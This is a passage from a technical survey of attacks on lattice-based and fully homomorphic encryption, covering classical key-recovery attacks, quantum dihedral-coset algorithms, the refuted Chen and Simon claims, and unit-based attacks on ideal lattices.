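The Arora–Ge attack, published in 2011, makes LWE itself easy if the errors are small enough. Suppose every error is 0 or 1. Then each equation satisfies

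(b − a·s)(b − a·s − 1) = 0 mod q

exactly, because one of the two factors is always zero. Multiplying out gives an equation in the secret's entries and their products in pairs. The attacker treats each product as a separate unknown. With n = 1,024 there are 525,824 unknowns, so about that many LWE equations are enough for Gaussian elimination, which takes roughly 2^57 operations.

Each additional possible error value adds a factor. If a library uses errors between −19 and 19, there are 39 factors and about 2^237 unknowns at the same dimension. A 50-megabyte FHE evaluation key at ring degree 32,768 holds fewer than a million equations. FHE errors are smaller than √n, so only the shortage of equations keeps this attack from running in subexponential time. Micciancio and Peikert showed in 2013 that such a shortage can give real protection, by proving that LWE with errors of 0 and 1 keeps a worst-case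 guarantee if the attacker gets only slightly more than n equations.

Ring-LWE can also fail because of the ring. In 2015 Elias, Lauter, Ozman and Stange described rings in which an attacker can replace each polynomial by a single number. For example, take polynomials modulo X^1024 + 2^31 − 2, with q = 2^31 − 1. Setting X = 1 in the defining polynomial gives exactly q, which is zero modulo q, so substituting X = 1 everywhere preserves the arithmetic. A Ring-LWE sample then becomes

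b(1) = a(1)·s(1) + e(1) mod q.

The number e(1) is the sum of 1,024 small errors and is typically about 100. There are only about two billion candidates for s(1). To distinguish the samples from random ones, the attacker tries every candidate and checks whether one leaves a small remainder in every sample.

FHE libraries normally use X^n + 1, where the substitution gives 2, so this attack fails. The polynomial has other roots modulo q, but substituting one of them multiplies the errors by large powers of that root, so their sum looks random. In 2016 Castryck, Iliashenko and Vercauteren found that some of the weak examples had equations with practically no error, which linear algebra solves directly. Peikert showed the same year that instances meeting the conditions of the Ring-LWE theorem resist this whole class of attack.

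### Signatures that traced out the secret key

GGH also came with a signature scheme. The signer hashes a message to a point in space and uses the secret basis to round it to a nearby lattice point, which is the signature. The difference between the two points lies inside a parallelepiped (a slanted box) whose edges are the secret basis vectors. Over many signatures, the differences spread almost evenly through the box. NTRUSign, a faster scheme from 2003, does the same with NTRU lattices.

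Nguyen and Regev (2006), in *Learning a Parallelepiped*, recovered the edges as follows:

1. Measure how widely the differences spread in each direction, and apply the linear map that makes the spread equal in all directions. The parallelepiped becomes a cube, though turned at an unknown angle.
2. Pick a direction and average the fourth power of the samples' components along it. For a cube whose sides run from −1 to 1, this average is 1/5 along an edge and higher in other directions, approaching 1/3 for a long diagonal in high dimensions.
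3. Start from a random direction and use gradient descent to find a minimum, which is an edge. Undo the linear map and round the result to whole numbers.

Nguyen and Regev broke NTRUSign with 400 signatures, although an earlier analysis had identified no attack that needed fewer than 100 million. Because of the symmetry of NTRU lattices, they could rotate the coordinates of the difference between each signature and its hashed message to get 251 samples, or 100,400 in all. Half of the parameter choices in a draft IEEE standard had no defence against this attack.

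The other half shifted the message slightly before signing. *Learning a Zonotope and More* (Ducas and Nguyen, 2012) broke that version too, using 8,000 signatures. The same technique broke Peregrine, a candidate in South Korea's 2023 competition, with about 25,000 signatures. Gentry, Peikert and Vaikuntanathan had already published a sound repair in 2008, a signing method that produces the same distribution of signatures whichever good basis the signer holds.

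### Keys recovered from published results

FHE has a similar leak at decryption. CKKS, published in 2017, computes on approximate numbers. Its decryption returns the message plus the error, which the user treats as rounding noise.

With the earlier secret (3, 5) and modulus 101, a message m is encrypted with error e as b = 3a₁ + 5a₂ + m + e. For a = (40, 63), m = 10 and e = 2, b is 43. Anyone who sees the ciphertext and the published result, m + e = 12, can subtract 12 from 43 to learn that 3·40 + 5·63 is 31 modulo 101. This is a linear equation in the secret with no error. A second result, for a = (17, 88), gives another, and the two equations have the unique solution (3, 5).

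Li and Micciancio (2021), in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, ran this attack on the main open-source CKKS libraries. They used ring degree 65,536 and a modulus of about 350 bits, for an estimated security well above 256 bits. Each run took between a few seconds and a minute, mostly spent generating keys and encrypting. The attack recovered the secret key every time except at extreme settings. According to OpenFHE's *Making CKKS More Secure*, if several organisations encrypt their data under one key and receive a model computed from all of it, any of them could decrypt the others' data.

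CKKS is still semantically secure if Ring-LWE is hard, despite this attack, because semantic security assumes the attacker sees no decryptions. Li and Micciancio proposed a stronger definition, IND-CPA^D, in which the attacker may also choose computations and see their decrypted results, provided the correct result does not reveal anything about which message the referee encrypted.

One repair is to add fresh noise to the decrypted result before publishing it, but an attacker can average the noise away if the operator decrypts the same ciphertext repeatedly. The operator also has to add enough noise to cover the worst-case error. *Key Recovery Attacks on Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Worst-Case Noise Flooding Countermeasures* (2024) recovers keys from implementations that estimate the error of a typical computation instead. Rounding the result until no trace of the error remains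 also works, but this effectively turns CKKS into an exact scheme.

Li and Micciancio believed that exact schemes were immune. In 2024, Cheon, Choe and colleagues pointed out in *Attacks Against the IND-CPAD Security of Exact FHE Schemes* that the proof assumes decryption almost never fails. They attacked the BFV scheme in the OpenFHE library by encrypting 0 and then doubling the ciphertext 44 times by adding it to itself. Each addition also doubles the error, until it occupies the place where the message belongs and decryption returns the original error. The library's estimate of the chance of failure was practically zero because it was based on the errors in the two added ciphertexts being independent, but in this attack they were identical.

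Cheon and colleagues attacked TFHE through a rounding step in bootstrapping. The rounding errors are public, and decryption tends to fail when they line up with the 1s in the secret key. Averaging the errors over 256 simulated failures revealed the whole key. At the default failure rate of about 2^−40, producing one failure would take around 300 years on a single processor thread, or about a year on specialised hardware.

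Plain LWE does not prevent such attacks. Checri, Sirdey and colleagues, in *On the practical CPAD security of "exact" and threshold FHE schemes*, applied a related method to Regev's original encryption scheme with n = 1,024, a parameter set the Lattice Estimator puts at 175 bits of security. They kept adding encryptions of 0 to themselves until decryption returned 1. The number of additions this took revealed the size of the error. They recovered the key with 8,427 encryptions and about 236,000 decryptions.

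### What a box can safely release

The argument that emissions reveal nothing assumes the observer sees no decrypted output. Suppose a box runs under CKKS, an observer copies its memory, and the operator publishes an answer that fills one ciphertext. The observer can subtract the answer from the ciphertext, usually solve for the key at once, and decrypt the whole recorded run. A box should therefore use an exact scheme, or at least round its answers so coarsely that the error cannot affect them.

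The danger in an exact scheme depends on how often decryption fails. Cheon and colleagues prove that seeing decryptions raises an attacker's advantage by at most the failure probability times the number of decryptions. If that probability is 2^−128 and the operator releases a million bits one at a time, the increase is at most about 2^−108. Long computations need very rare failures anyway to give correct results. A program that needed 2^80 bootstraps, each failing with probability 2^−40, would have about a trillion errors and probably never produce a meaningful answer.

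The estimated failure probability has to hold for the worst computation the box could perform, since OpenFHE's estimate was tiny and still wrong. The box's fixed circuit helps, because the author of the program inside cannot choose which ciphertexts the machine adds together, and the operator can analyse the circuit in advance. Checri and colleagues also found that HElib's version of BGV resisted their attack, because the library tracks an upper bound on the noise and does not decrypt once the bound is too high.

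An observer generally has to know the correct answer to recognise a failure. Someone who wrote the program might know it, but Christiano's protocol limits what that person can learn, because the operator first decrypts only one pass-or-fail bit.

### The record of plain LWE

| Design | Proposed | Broken | Cause | Does plain LWE share the flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle–Hellman knapsack | 1978 | 1982 | special structure | no |
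| GGH encryption | 1997 | 1999 | special structure in the errors | no, its errors take many values |
| GGH signatures and NTRUSign | 1997, 2003 | 2006 | leakage | not in encryption |
| NTRU-based FHE | 2012–13 | 2016–17 | special structure, parameters outside the proof | no |
| LWE with tiny errors | – | 2011 | parameters outside the proof | only with far more equations than schemes release |
| Ring-LWE in unusual rings | – | 2015–16 | special structure, parameters outside the proof | no |
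| CKKS with published results | 2017 | 2021 | wrong security definition | yes, if decryption returns the error |
| Exact FHE with published results | 2011–16 | 2024 | wrong security definition | yes, if decryption can fail |

Special structure is the most common cause of the breaks in the table, and it also led to the break of Soliloquy, a scheme based on ideal lattices. Plain LWE has very little structure to exploit. Its defenders often claim that, at recommended parameters, it has lost bits of security but has never been broken. No public attack contradicts this if the claim is about the LWE problem and not about every way of using it.

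But the recommended parameters have changed. In 2011 Lindner and Peikert proposed plain LWE encryption with n = 256, q = 4,093 and errors of standard deviation 3.3, and rated it roughly comparable to AES-128. Under the cost model of the 2018 FHE standard, the same parameters provide fewer than 100 bits of security. Nobody has published a break, but no designer would recommend them today.

A more serious objection is survivorship bias. Cryptographers trust plain LWE partly because the alternatives failed, and some problem had to be the last one unbroken. *FINAL Faster FHE instantiated with NTRU and LWE*, from the FHE software company Zama, notes that nearly fifteen years of research had left only schemes based on LWE and Ring-LWE, which it calls "not a good situation to be in". Earlier survivors did not always last. After most knapsack schemes had been broken, Odlyzko named the Chor–Rivest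 scheme as one of the most attractive of those remaining, and Serge Vaudenay broke its proposed parameters in 1998. In February 2025, no known attack on module lattices beat the general ones, according to de Boer and van Woerden's *Lattice-based Cryptography*, but Anthropic's algorithm did so 21 months later.

A worst-case proof does not guarantee that a scheme is secure in practice. The Ajtai–Dwork encryption scheme of 1997 had such a proof, but Nguyen and Stern showed a year later that every realistic version of it was insecure.

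The dates in the table favour plain LWE, however. Most of the named schemes fell within about four years of publication. Regev defined LWE in 2005, before most of these failures, and the problem has not changed since, so nobody chose it in hindsight as the survivor among many similar problems. Twenty-one years without a break is much better evidence of security than the knapsack or GGH schemes ever had. But it is mainly evidence about what human cryptanalysts notice, and they can be slow to notice simple things. Nguyen's attack on GGH, which begins with arithmetic modulo 6, took two years to appear, and the attack on CKKS, which begins with a subtraction, took about three.

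## Quantum algorithms for plain LWE

Attempts to break plain LWE with quantum algorithms have also failed. Two researchers have announced polynomial-time algorithms that would have broken it, but other cryptographers refuted both within ten days. A correct polynomial-time algorithm would weaken LWE far more than the quantum speed-ups of sieving do.

### Why Shor's algorithm does not carry over

Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm factors a number by finding a period. The powers of 7 modulo 15 are 7, 4, 13, 1 and then 7 again, so their period is 4. So 15 divides 7⁴ − 1 = (7² − 1)(7² + 1) = 48 · 50, and it shares the factor 3 with 48 and the factor 5 with 50. For a number with hundreds of digits, the period is far too long to find by listing powers.

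A quantum computer can compute 7^x mod 15 for a huge number of values of x in superposition, but reading out the result gives the answer for only one random x (*Thirty Years Later, a Speed Boost for Quantum Factoring*, Quanta Magazine, 2023). Shor's algorithm avoids this problem by measuring only the power, not x. If the power is 13, x is left in a superposition of 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on. A Fourier transform turns this evenly spaced sequence into sharp peaks. Their positions depend on the spacing but not on the random starting point, so a few measurements reveal the period.

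The method works for hidden patterns in any commutative group, where the order of operations makes no difference. In 2002 Regev showed that lattice problems can be turned into the problem of finding a hidden pattern in the dihedral group, the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon with N sides. This group is not commutative, because rotating then reflecting gives a different result from reflecting then rotating. The quantum computer also gets only two points at a time from a lattice, instead of a long evenly spaced sequence.

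### The dihedral coset problem

The dihedral coset problem (DCP) is to find a secret number d, given many quantum states of the form

|0, x⟩ + |1, x + d mod N⟩.

Each state is a superposition of two register contents, one with the value x and the other with x + d, where x is unknown and drawn at random for each state. Measuring a state directly gives only one of these values, which reveals nothing about d.

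Regev's reduction produces these states from a lattice that contains one vector u much shorter than the rest:

1. Prepare a superposition over a huge number of lattice points in two families, labelled 0 and 1. Most points in one family have a partner in the other, displaced by u.
2. Divide space into cubes that are large compared with u but too small to hold unrelated lattice points. Measure which cube the point is in. This usually leaves one pair of partners.
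3. Pack each point's n coordinates into a single large number. The difference d between the partners' numbers then encodes u.

If the wall of a cube separates two partners, the state contains only one point and is useless. These faulty states are rarer when u is shorter, so the length of u determines how many a DCP algorithm must tolerate. According to *Beyond LWE* (Fernandez, 2026), an algorithm that tolerates a fault rate of 1/(log N)^f finds u if the other vectors are longer than u by a factor of about n^(1/2+2f).

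FHE is very exposed to such an algorithm. In the earlier example with an 881-bit modulus, the hidden vector in the attacker's 65,550-dimensional lattice is about 2^438 times shorter than the shortest vector of a typical lattice of that size. With f = 1, Regev's reduction needs it to be only about 2^40 times shorter, ignoring constants. For Kyber-512, the hidden vector is only about ten times shorter, so the theorem doesn't apply.

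### Kuperberg's sieve

DCP algorithms usually begin by applying a Fourier transform to the second register and measuring it. The result is a random but known label y between 0 and N − 1, along with a single qubit

|0⟩ + ω^(yd)|1⟩, where ω = e^(2πi/N).

The unknown x has disappeared, and d now determines an angle equal to yd/N of a full turn. If y is N/2, this angle is a half turn when d is odd and zero when d is even, so one measurement shows whether d is odd or even. Repeating the method recovers the other bits of d, but the label y is random and almost never equals N/2.

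In 2005 Greg Kuperberg published a way to produce a qubit with the right label. Measuring whether the bits of two qubits with labels y₁ and y₂ agree leaves a qubit with label y₁ + y₂ or y₁ − y₂, with equal probability. If the two labels end in the same binary digits, their difference ends in zeros.

Suppose N = 2^101. After ten rounds that each clear ten binary digits, every remaining label is either 0 or N/2. Each round needs at least about a thousand qubits to find enough matching pairs. Only about a quarter of the qubits survive a round, because pairing halves the number and half the pairs produce a sum instead of a difference. The sieve therefore starts with roughly 2^30 qubits. Waiting for the label N/2 to appear by chance would take about 2^101 qubits.

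In general, the sieve's running time and the number of samples it needs are both 2 to a power proportional to √(log N). This is subexponential for DCP but not for lattices, because Regev's packing step makes N about 4n² bits long. The square root of 4n² is 2n, so the sieve takes time exponential in n, as classical lattice sieves do.

The sieve also needs too many samples. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry (2026) explain in *A Fourier-Label Information-Loss Barrier for Dihedral Coset Algorithms* that algorithms like Kuperberg's require exact samples, and that the number they require grows with their running time. Regev's reduction produces some faulty samples, and the known algorithms cannot handle as many faults as a superpolynomial number of samples would contain.

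Researchers disagree about whether this mismatch is an accident. In the comments on Aaronson (2024), *That IACR preprint*, Daniel Simon, whose 1994 algorithm inspired Shor's, called the mismatch "a weird quirk" of the reduction. Kuperberg replied that it might be intrinsic, since the quantum algorithms for the dihedral problem and the classical ones for lattices are both sieves. No one has proved either view. O(log N) samples contain enough information to determine d, but the known ways of extracting d from so few samples take exponential time.

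### LWE as a longer superposition

In 2018 Brakerski, Kirshanova, Stehlé and Wen linked LWE to an extended version of DCP, in which each state has more than two terms:

|0, x⟩ + |1, x + s⟩ + |2, x + 2s⟩ + …

Here x and s are vectors of n numbers modulo q, s is the LWE secret, and the terms may have unequal weights. This extrapolated dihedral coset problem (EDCP) is equivalent to LWE in the sense that a quantum computer can efficiently turn either into the other, with some loss in the parameters. The number of terms grows with the modulus-to-noise ratio and shrinks as the attacker asks for more states.

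FHE's large ratios therefore give long superpositions, which look more like the evenly spaced sequences in Shor's algorithm. Andrew Childs and Wim van Dam found a polynomial-time algorithm for a related problem in which the secret is a single number modulo N and the superposition has at least N^ε terms, for some fixed ε > 0. But an LWE secret has q^n possible values and its superposition has at most q distinct terms, so ε would be at most 1/n, which shrinks as the dimension n grows.

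Kuperberg's sieve can also run directly on vectors, but at FHE sizes it is far slower than the classical attack. With n = 32,768 and an 881-bit modulus, the secret is about 29 million bits long. The sieve's running time is exponential in the square root of that length, so it would take roughly 2^5,400 steps, before allowing for constants in the exponent. The classical attack on the same parameters takes about 2^128.

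### Chen's nine steps

In an April 2024 paper, Yilei Chen tried to solve LWE directly. According to Chen, the algorithm ran in polynomial time when q was at least about β⁴m², ignoring logarithmic factors, where β is the size of the errors and m is the number of equations. It repeated a nine-step quantum routine, and each run was supposed to produce one exact linear equation in the secret and the errors. A number of runs proportional to n would then give a system that Gaussian elimination could solve.

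The routine begins with a superposition of points along a line in the direction of the secret vector. This state resembles an EDCP state without the counter. The amplitudes follow a Gaussian function with complex variance, so their magnitude follows a bell curve while their phase rotates faster farther from the centre. The Fourier transform of such a function usually looks chaotic, but at certain widths of the Gaussian it consists of narrow, evenly spaced peaks. Chen named this pattern a Karst wave, after karst hills.

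An ordinary Fourier transform reveals frequencies but not positions, so Chen used windowed transforms. A windowed transform multiplies the state by a second complex Gaussian with a random centre, either before or after the Fourier transform, and a measurement reveals that centre. Chen chose the windows so that this partial information about position could be combined with the frequencies. By the seventh step only the turning phases were left, and the ninth step was meant to convert them into an equation.

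The ninth step of Chen's algorithm extended a state over a longer range, which is valid only if the state repeats with a certain period, but this state did not. Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found the error on 18 April, eight days after the date on the paper. Schneier (2024), in *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*, reproduces the note in which Chen withdrew the claim and said he did not know how to fix it.

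Zhang proposed a replacement for the last two steps in September 2025. The following month, *So about that Quantum Lattice Thing* (Apon, 2025) raised several objections, including that one of the operations could not be computed without already knowing the secret. Zhang has since removed that operation. But Fernandez points out that the latest version assumes extra information about a random offset, without showing how to obtain that information from LWE samples.

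If Chen's attack had worked, it would have threatened FHE much more than ordinary encryption. Smart tested it against typical parameters in *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE*, while experts were still checking Chen's paper. For the FHE scheme BGV, he used a modulus of about 2^1,024, errors of about 5 and some 2^25 equations. With those errors and that many equations, the attack needs a modulus of only about 2^59, so BGV easily meets the condition. Kyber's modulus of 3,329 is far too small, since the square of the number of equations alone is at least 262,144. The FHE scheme TFHE doesn't meet the condition either, because its errors are around 2^32 and their fourth power exceeds its modulus of 2^64.

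Two days later Smart concluded that BGV was probably safe, because other constraints in the paper required more than 2^29 equations. An attacker can make extra equations by adding existing ones together, but this makes the errors larger. This objection seems weak for such a large modulus, because even with 2^35 equations and errors a million times larger, β⁴m² would be about 2^159. Any refined version of the algorithm could probably have broken BGV.

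One commenter on Aaronson's post pointed out that FHE would still have resisted ordinary computers. This would protect recordings of a box only until someone builds a large quantum computer.

### Later results on EDCP

At CRYPTO 2025, Bai, Jangir, Kirshanova, Ngo and Youmans presented a working algorithm for EDCP that runs in quasi-polynomial time when q is a power of two. It adapts an earlier algorithm by Bonnetain and Naya-Plasencia, which is easiest to follow for states with two terms.

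After a Fourier transform, each state has a label consisting of n numbers modulo q = 2^r. Among any n + 1 labels, some subset has a sum whose entries are all even, and linear algebra modulo 2 finds it. Combining the corresponding qubits produces a qubit labeled by this sum. As in Kuperberg's sieve, some labels may be subtracted instead of added, but the entries are still even. After r − 1 rounds, every entry is 0 or q/2, and measuring the qubit gives a parity equation for the secret.

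Each round may use up n + 1 labels to make one. For n = 1,024 and q = 1,024, nine rounds could take 1,025^9, or about 2^90, samples for each equation. The reduction from LWE produces far fewer valid states than that, since their number is below the modulus-to-noise ratio, which is less than q. This method can need about n^(r−1), and the gap grows with the modulus. The version by Bai and colleagues also requires a quasi-polynomial number of samples, and they state that it does not affect LWE at standard parameters.

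At CRYPTO 2026, Weiqiang Wen and Jinwei Zheng extended the 2018 link to Module-LWE. They proved that search Module-LWE is equivalent to a structured form of EDCP, which reduces to ordinary EDCP. Their theorem covers polynomials modulo X^n + 1 with n a power of two, a fixed module rank and a modulus that is polynomial in n. ML-KEM uses rings of this type, but Fernandez found that the paper's published bound does not cover ML-KEM's parameters. The first ordinary EDCP instance the reduction produces also has modulus q^n + 1, which is almost 3,000 bits long for ML-KEM.

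The structured form might be easier than ordinary EDCP, and Wen and Zheng invite cryptanalysts to find out. Ivezic (2026), in *A Peer-Reviewed CRYPTO 2026 Paper Just Gave ML-KEM's Foundation a New Quantum Target*, points out that plain LWE is linked directly to EDCP. Avoiding rings and modules therefore protects a box against Anthropic's algorithm for structured lattices, but not against a general breakthrough on dihedral problems.

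### Simon's claim

Daniel Simon's draft *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* became public on 6 August 2026. Simon (2026) claimed that its algorithm tolerated a fault rate of about 1/log n and would therefore solve LWE and approximate SVP. According to Fernandez, a correct algorithm of this kind would also have solved essentially all the LWE instances that Chen's was meant to solve.

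Simon started from a method that Regev had described alongside the 2002 reduction. Regev's method combines all the qubits at once, rather than in pairs as Kuperberg's does. This gives a superposition over every selection of labels, in which each selection's phase depends on d and on the sum of its labels. Measuring every bit of this sum except the highest leaves a phase that depends only on the highest bit and on whether d is odd. If the quantum computer could erase the record of which labels each selection contains, one more measurement would reveal whether d is odd. Regev's method erases this record by computing the selection from its sum. That is a subset-sum problem, like the one behind knapsack encryption, and nobody knows a fast way to solve it at these sizes.

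Simon claimed that his algorithm could erase the record without solving subset sum. It divides the labels into small groups and computes the first few bits of each group's sum. It then measures the selection bits in a different basis and uses only the groups for which every result is zero. Even if correct, the algorithm would have been impractical, because it needed more than 12·n^13 samples to find each bit of an n-bit secret. For n = 1,000, that is over 10^40 samples.

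*The ePrint:2026/1591 Quantum Algorithm Does Not Solve DCP* (Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry, 2026), posted on 15 August, shows that the algorithm itself cannot work, so a better proof would not help. The groups are small, so the lower bits of a label almost never affect the first few bits of a group's sum. The algorithm therefore behaves almost exactly as if it had discarded the lower two-thirds of every label.

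Those lower bits are essential. The parity of d shows up only as interference between different selections that share the same measured sum. Two selections that match for one choice of lower bits nearly always differ for another. Averaging over the discarded bits therefore removes almost all the interference. If there are Q samples and the algorithm keeps only K possible values for each label, its advantage in guessing the parity is at most

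Q · √(K/N).

With N = 2^n and K = 2^(n/3), this is Q · 2^(−n/3), which is negligible for any polynomial Q. The refutation also covers repeated runs, where either the algorithm gives almost no information about the parity or its expected running time is at least about 2^(n/9). For comparison, Bernstein (2026) estimated the running time of Regev's original approach, combined with a known subset-sum algorithm, at around 2^(2n/9).

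Gupte and colleagues first proved a version specific to Simon's algorithm. They then found the general theorem in conversation with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and used them to write a proof in Lean. The computer check covers a mathematical model of the algorithm, so people still have to confirm that the mathematical model matches Simon's description, which he revised several times.

Others had already found gaps in the original argument. Apon gave a one-page counterexample to one of its four lemmas. Guo and Yang (2026), in *Rigorous Statements and Proofs of the Lemmas in Simon's Algorithm*, proved versions of all four, but only by assuming that the division into used and unused groups is fixed in advance. In Simon's algorithm, the division depends on the measurement results.

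Simon has not withdrawn the claim. In October he argued that the refutation makes wrong predictions because his algorithm keeps only runs with particular measurement results. Fernandez replies that the theorem covers this selection. If the algorithm keeps about one run in n, selection can increase the advantage by at most a factor of about n, so the advantage remains negligible.

### Who can check a quantum attack

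Researchers can test a classical attack by running it on small instances, as they did with most of the broken schemes, but they usually have to judge a quantum attack by its proof. Large quantum computers don't exist, and the work needed to simulate one grows exponentially with the size of the instance. Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits made a similar point about Anthropic's structured-lattice algorithm, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

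So far, cryptographers have settled prominent claims quickly. In 2016 Lior Eldar and Peter Shor announced an algorithm for a related lattice problem, and a commenter on Aaronson's blog recalled that it seemed plausible for only a day or so before Regev pointed out the mistake. Chen's claim took longer, and after a week none of the experts Aaronson had asked was ready to give a verdict. Checkers make mistakes too. Shmueli (2024) reported a different error in Chen's paper on 16 April, in *A Note on Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, and withdrew the note three days later.

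Few people can do this work. An online group for discussing Chen's paper attracted 400 members in two days, but Chen credited only two people with finding the bug. Ivezic's *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) names many of the people involved in Simon's case, and several had close ties to the subject. Kirshanova had co-written both the 2018 equivalence and the 2025 EDCP algorithm. Simon's draft cited Ragavan for some of its claimed consequences, and Ragavan then helped refute it. Bernstein's *Relaxing constraints in Simon's algorithm* (2026) generalised the algorithm a week after its release and explicitly offered no evidence on whether either version worked.

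Chen's and Simon's claims got this attention because they came from respected researchers and threatened widely used standards. An equally complicated paper by someone unknown might wait much longer for a careful reader. A correct algorithm kept secret would get no outside scrutiny.

### Are near misses a warning?

Two serious claims in less than three years are weaker evidence that a real break is close than they may seem, because neither algorithm turned out to solve even a slightly easier version of the instances its author had targeted. Both put the secret into a superposition but failed to extract it, and Regev's method had already reached that point in 2002. Simon's attempt left attackers with a theorem that rules out any algorithm that follows Regev's method but discards more than about log n bits of each label.

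The quantum algorithms that held up have mostly solved problems that classical computers can also solve efficiently. In 2021 Chen, Liu and Zhandry found an efficient quantum algorithm for a problem about short solutions to linear equations, for which no fast classical method was then known. Kothari, O'Donnell and Wu later gave an efficient classical algorithm for it in *No exponential quantum speedup for SIS^∞ anymore* (2025). Eldar and Hallgren found a quantum algorithm for a special class of lattices, but Ducas and van Woerden noticed that LLL, a classical algorithm, already solves those instances. This is modest evidence that quantum methods offer no large advantage on general lattices.

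The evidence that plain LWE resists quantum algorithms is only modest because so few people have tried to find one. In 24 years, a small group of researchers has made a handful of serious attempts, often starting from the same reductions. Simon wrote in 2024 that he had for years expected a polynomial-time algorithm and had never thought the obstacles fundamental. His own attempt failed, but he could still be right, because the refutation rules out one family of methods and leaves the hardness of the dihedral coset problem (DCP) open.

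## Attacks that use ring and module structure

Quantum algorithms have made much more progress against lattices built from polynomials than against lattices in general. The polynomial multiplication that makes Ring-LWE and Module-LWE fast also lets attackers use a large body of number theory. Starting in 2014, cryptanalysts used this theory to break schemes based on ideal lattices. In November 2026, an AI system found the first attack of this kind that applies to Ring-LWE and Module-LWE.

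### Symmetries, ideals and units

The simplest structured lattices are ideal lattices, whose vectors are polynomials modulo X^n + 1 with whole-number coefficients. Multiplying any vector in the lattice by X gives another of the same length, so an attacker who finds one short vector has n of them. This symmetry alone helps only a little. A sieve can store one of these vectors in place of all n, which saves at most a factor of about n, or 15 bits at n = 32,768. The blocks that BKZ works on generally lack the symmetry, so most attacks can't make even this saving.

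Units are more useful to an attacker. A unit is a polynomial whose inverse also has whole-number coefficients. For n = 4, u = 1 + X + X² and 1 − X² + X³ are both units, because their product is 1 when X⁴ is replaced by −1.

The multiples of a polynomial g form an ideal, and g is called its generator. If u is a unit, g·u generates the same ideal, because g and g·u are multiples of each other. An ideal therefore has infinitely many generators, nearly all with huge coefficients. Several early schemes published an ideal and kept a short generator, one with small coefficients, as the secret key.

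### Soliloquy and the Smart–Vercauteren scheme

Craig Gentry's first FHE scheme, from 2009, used ideal lattices. Nigel Smart and Frederik Vercauteren simplified it the following year so that the secret key was a single short generator. Researchers at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had privately designed a similar encryption scheme called Soliloquy.

A toy key shows how both schemes fail. Let n = 4 and let the secret be g = 2 + X. The public key is the pair of numbers 17 and 15, which describes the ideal of all polynomials whose value at X = 15 is a multiple of 17. The attack goes as follows:

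1. Find any generator of the ideal, however long. Suppose this gives h = −17 − 5X + 10X² + 19X³.
2. Compute the absolute value of h at the complex roots of X⁴ + 1. The four roots form two mirror-image pairs, and h has size 39.4 on one pair and 0.105 on the other. For the unit u, the sizes are 2.414 and 0.414.
3. Divide h by u until the two sizes are as close as possible, since a short generator is of similar size everywhere. Three divisions give 2.80 and 1.47. A fourth gives 1.16 and 3.56, which is less balanced.
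4. Stop at three. The polynomial h/u³ is 2 + X, the secret key.

Step 1 is hard for ordinary computers but not for quantum ones. Taking logarithms of the sizes turns multiplication by units into addition, so the units become a repeating pattern in ordinary space. Finding that pattern is a period-finding problem in a commutative group, the kind Shor's method solves. In 2014, Eisenträger, Hallgren, Kitaev and Song published a quantum algorithm that computes the units in time polynomial in the degree. Earlier algorithms were efficient only for fixed degrees. In 2016, Biasse and Song extended the method to find generators.

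Simple rounding solves step 3 in the rings that cryptographers prefer. The step is to choose which units to divide out. A ring of degree n has n/2 − 1 independent units, so this is a closest vector problem in n/2 − 1 dimensions. It could also have been hard, but in these rings the logarithms of the units (1 − X^j)/(1 − X), for odd j, form a good basis that is close enough to perpendicular for rounding to work.

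Three GCHQ researchers announced in October 2014 that they had abandoned Soliloquy because of this attack. Ronald Cramer, Léo Ducas, Chris Peikert and Oded Regev proved in 2016 that the rounding step works for secret keys drawn from the usual distributions.

In 2017 Biasse and four colleagues showed that the Smart–Vercauteren scheme can be attacked without a quantum computer. They found a classical way to do step 1 in time 2 to the power of roughly √n, and recovered a key at n = 256, the smallest size the scheme's designers had proposed. According to the cr.yp.to blog, cryptographers still debate the security of some ideal lattices, but only ones beyond those in Gentry's system.

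### From one generator to every ideal

Most ideals have no single generator, and the hardness theorem for Ring-LWE starts from ideals of every kind. Cramer, Ducas and Benjamin Wesolowski extended the attack to all of them in 2017:

1. Given an ideal I, look for a second ideal J such that the product I·J has a single generator. J has to be small, or the vectors at the end will be long.
2. Run the quantum algorithm to find a generator of I·J.
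3. Divide out units as before. Every element of I·J also belongs to I, so the result is a fairly short vector of the original lattice.

The first step relies on further symmetries of the ring, which replace X by X^j for odd j and so turn one small ideal into many. Stickelberger's 1890 theorem gives combinations of these ideals that always have a single generator, and the attacker uses these combinations to keep J small.

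The algorithm runs in polynomial time and finds a vector within a factor of about 2^√n of the shortest, ignoring logarithmic terms in the exponent. BKZ would take roughly 2^√n steps to do as well. Most of the approximation factor comes from step 3, because even the shortest generator of a typical ideal is much longer than the ideal's shortest vector.

The analysis assumed the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed. Aaronson (2026) mentions in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic has since proved it. The algorithm still depends on some unproved assumptions about the rings, but experts consider these plausible.

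Ducas, Maxime Plançon and Wesolowski measured the algorithm's hidden constants in 2019. They didn't need a quantum computer because the steps that determine the vector's length are classical. They predicted that the algorithm would find shorter vectors than BKZ with block size 300 only above degree 24,000 or so. ML-KEM's rings have degree 256, but FHE commonly uses degree 32,768.

Alice Pellet-Mary, Guillaume Hanrot and Damien Stehlé showed in the same year that an attacker can find much shorter vectors after an exponentially long computation that depends only on the ring. Nearly every FHE library uses the same few rings, so an attacker could reuse the computation for one ring against every user of that ring.

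### Why Ring-LWE held out

None of this broke Ring-LWE, because an ideal lattice has rank one and the lattice an attacker builds from Ring-LWE samples has rank two or more.

The move from rank 1 to rank 2 matters because matrix multiplication is not commutative. Two generators of an ideal differ by a unit, and logarithms work there because units can be multiplied in any order. Two bases of a rank-2 module differ by a 2-by-2 matrix of polynomials. Because the order of multiplication changes the result for matrices, the logarithm method fails and Shor's method has no repeating pattern to find.

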